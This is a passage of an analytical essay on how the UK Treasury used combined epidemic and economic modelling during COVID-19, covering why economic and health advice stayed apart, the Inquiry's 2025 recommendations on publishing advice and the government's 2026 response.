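The clearest case of a decision linked to both epidemiological and economic evidence comes from early 2021, and the Treasury's combined model was not central to it. The Institute for Government reports that analysts from the Treasury, the Cabinet Office, SPI-M and the Joint Biosecurity Centre used a simple epidemic model to look for the least costly way of keeping hospital admissions below a threshold. The original DAEDALUS addressed much the same problem.

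Benford describes a ranking of restrictions by how much they slowed the virus relative to their economic cost. Compulsory masks ranked well and shop closures badly. According to Benford, the ranking helped determine the order in which the government lifted restrictions and its plans for bringing them back.

The Treasury used differences between regions for the economic half of the ranking. In autumn 2020, the government placed areas of England in tiers with different rules. Analysts used Google's phone-location data, which they had already related to GDP, to compare how far activity fell in each tier. They published the results with the March 2021 Budget. Areas in stricter tiers also had more virus and probably more frightened residents, so the rules may not explain all of the difference.

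The analysts also found that the cost of a given restriction fell over time as businesses adapted. Some restaurants, for example, set up tables outdoors. A tool that uses one country's losses from spring 2020 to estimate the cost of a later closure will therefore tend to overstate it.

The ranking did not determine how quickly to reopen. Benford writes that the pace depended on a judgement about how the virus would evolve, which was hardest to make when a new variant was emerging. The Treasury's economic estimates for the plan came mostly from studies of actual restrictions rather than from the combined model.

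Benford calls the resulting plan an exemplar of cooperation across government. The Institute for Government's interviewees also thought decision-making had improved, and the institute concludes that the improvement led to much better policy outcomes. The interviews are reasonable evidence that the process improved. The claim about outcomes is harder to support, because vaccines arrived at the same time and nobody knows how the reopening would have gone under the old process.

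### How useful the combined model was

Lombardelli told the Inquiry that the combined model "gave us some insight" but was not particularly useful for decisions about restrictions. Beckett writes that its broad lessons were that an uncontrolled virus would do great economic damage and that well-designed targeted measures would do the least. He adds that the model could not show which measures to choose or where to apply them. The Institute for Government reports that the model's results played no major part in advice to ministers.

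The Treasury gives two main reasons. Small changes in the assumptions produced large changes in the results, and the relationships the model needed kept changing as firms and households adapted. Lombardelli said in a June 2022 speech that the Treasury could have built such models "all day long, and they would have been wrong".

Economics Observatory, a website where academic economists write about policy, published a response to that speech. Its main argument is that the government already based decisions on estimates of R, and epidemic models are also very sensitive to those estimates. Officials who reject a formal model still reason about how the virus and the economy will interact, and this reasoning is also a model, but one that is harder for others to examine. On this view, a model's sensitivity is itself a useful finding because it shows where a policy could fail.

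The August runs support that argument. The sensitivity tests showed that Advise could fail badly if the health assumptions were slightly wrong, an important finding for a government choosing between advice and orders. Beckett says that one aim was to identify which assumptions to monitor. The second reason is stronger, because historical data cannot correct a model if the relationships it describes keep changing.

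Later witness statements show that the Treasury had a model combining epidemics and economics, although the article says that nobody in government used one. The article also goes too far in arguing that even a crude combined model could have prevented mistakes such as Eat Out to Help Out, the Treasury's subsidy for restaurant meals in August 2020. The Treasury had a crude combined model that month, and Lombardelli told the Inquiry that she did not know whether anyone had considered the risk that the subsidy would increase infections.

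The Bank of England also built a combined model early in the pandemic, but for a more modest purpose. According to the Institute for Government, it helped the committee that sets interest rates understand how voluntary distancing, the timing of lockdowns and a future vaccine would affect the economy. The Bank's researchers found it most useful in the first months, when they had little data. The committee did not have to choose a lockdown policy, so the model could help even if it was wrong about the details.

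### Why economic and health advice stayed apart

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told MPs in March 2021 that all the considerations came together only "at the prime minister's desk". Interviewees told the Institute for Government that for much of 2020, health and Treasury officials formed opposing camps, each preparing its own minister. One called the process a tug of war. Each side had reason to take a more extreme position than its evidence supported, because it expected the other to do the same.

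Officials had discussed alternatives in June 2020, when Ben Warner, an adviser in the prime minister's office, chaired a seminar with economists. Lombardelli's email afterwards listed three options: an economic equivalent of SAGE, a single model covering both health and the economy, or something less formal. The economists rejected the second option. Lombardelli told the Inquiry that no single model could also cover education, inequality and other public services.

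Her objection is valid, but a ministry could still use a model that covers only deaths and output and leave the rest to judgement, as the Treasury began to do the following month.

The government never set up the proposed economic SAGE, and accounts differ on why. The Institute for Government says senior Treasury officials vetoed it. Beckett writes that, as far as the Treasury is aware, nobody formally proposed it, and Lombardelli said she knew of no specific proposal that the Treasury had shut down. Informal resistance from the Treasury would be consistent with both accounts.

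Beckett defends the result. SAGE brings in scientific expertise that the government does not normally have, while Britain already has permanent economic institutions in the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts. Publishing gloomy projections could also frighten markets and cause some of the projected damage.

The first argument has a gap because, as the Institute for Government points out, the Bank and the Office for Budget Responsibility can model only policies that the government has announced. Neither could compare a circuit breaker with the alternatives before the decision. The second argument applies to some economic forecasts more than others. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, asked Lombardelli whether sharing more had any risk. Lombardelli said the practical risk was that busy officials would have had less time for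 analysis and for advising ministers. She added that it can be hard to separate modelling from policy advice.

In January 2021, Treasury officials proposed a council of outside economists. Sunak agreed, but the prime minister's office stopped engaging with the plan that May and the council never met. In October 2022, the Treasury created a similar group, which meets in private and publishes no minutes.

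### The case for publishing economic advice

SAGE began publishing its papers and minutes in May 2020, but the Treasury published little of its analysis that year. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for an economic analysis but had not received one when MPs voted on the November lockdown. It said Parliament should not have to decide on such far-reaching measures without one.

Publishing would have let outside economists check the combined model while the decision was still open. They could have asked why the September briefing used the first lockdown as a guide to the cost of a second. Publishing would also have shown MPs how uncertain the model's results were. But an early result such as the "sweet spot" could have encouraged people to relax before the sensitivity tests were finished.

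The Inquiry's November 2025 report recommended that in future national emergencies the government routinely publish its technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters as early as possible. It allowed exceptions for reasons such as national security and commercial confidentiality.

The UK Government (2026) said in its reply of 25 March that it broadly agreed with the report's recommendations, but its specific commitments on publication cover only scientific advice. SAGE's papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate", and the office that supports the committee will try to do this as soon as practicable. On economic advice, the government refers to crisis guidance, updated in 2025, on how to consider technical advice, which can include economic factors. It also promises to keep reviewing guidance on who should publish what.

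The response does not commit the government to releasing economic modelling during an emergency. It leaves the decision to the government of the day, which would weigh the risks of publishing against public opinion, the nature of the emergency and how far the advice had developed. A preliminary model like the Treasury's in August 2020 could therefore stay private in the next pandemic too.
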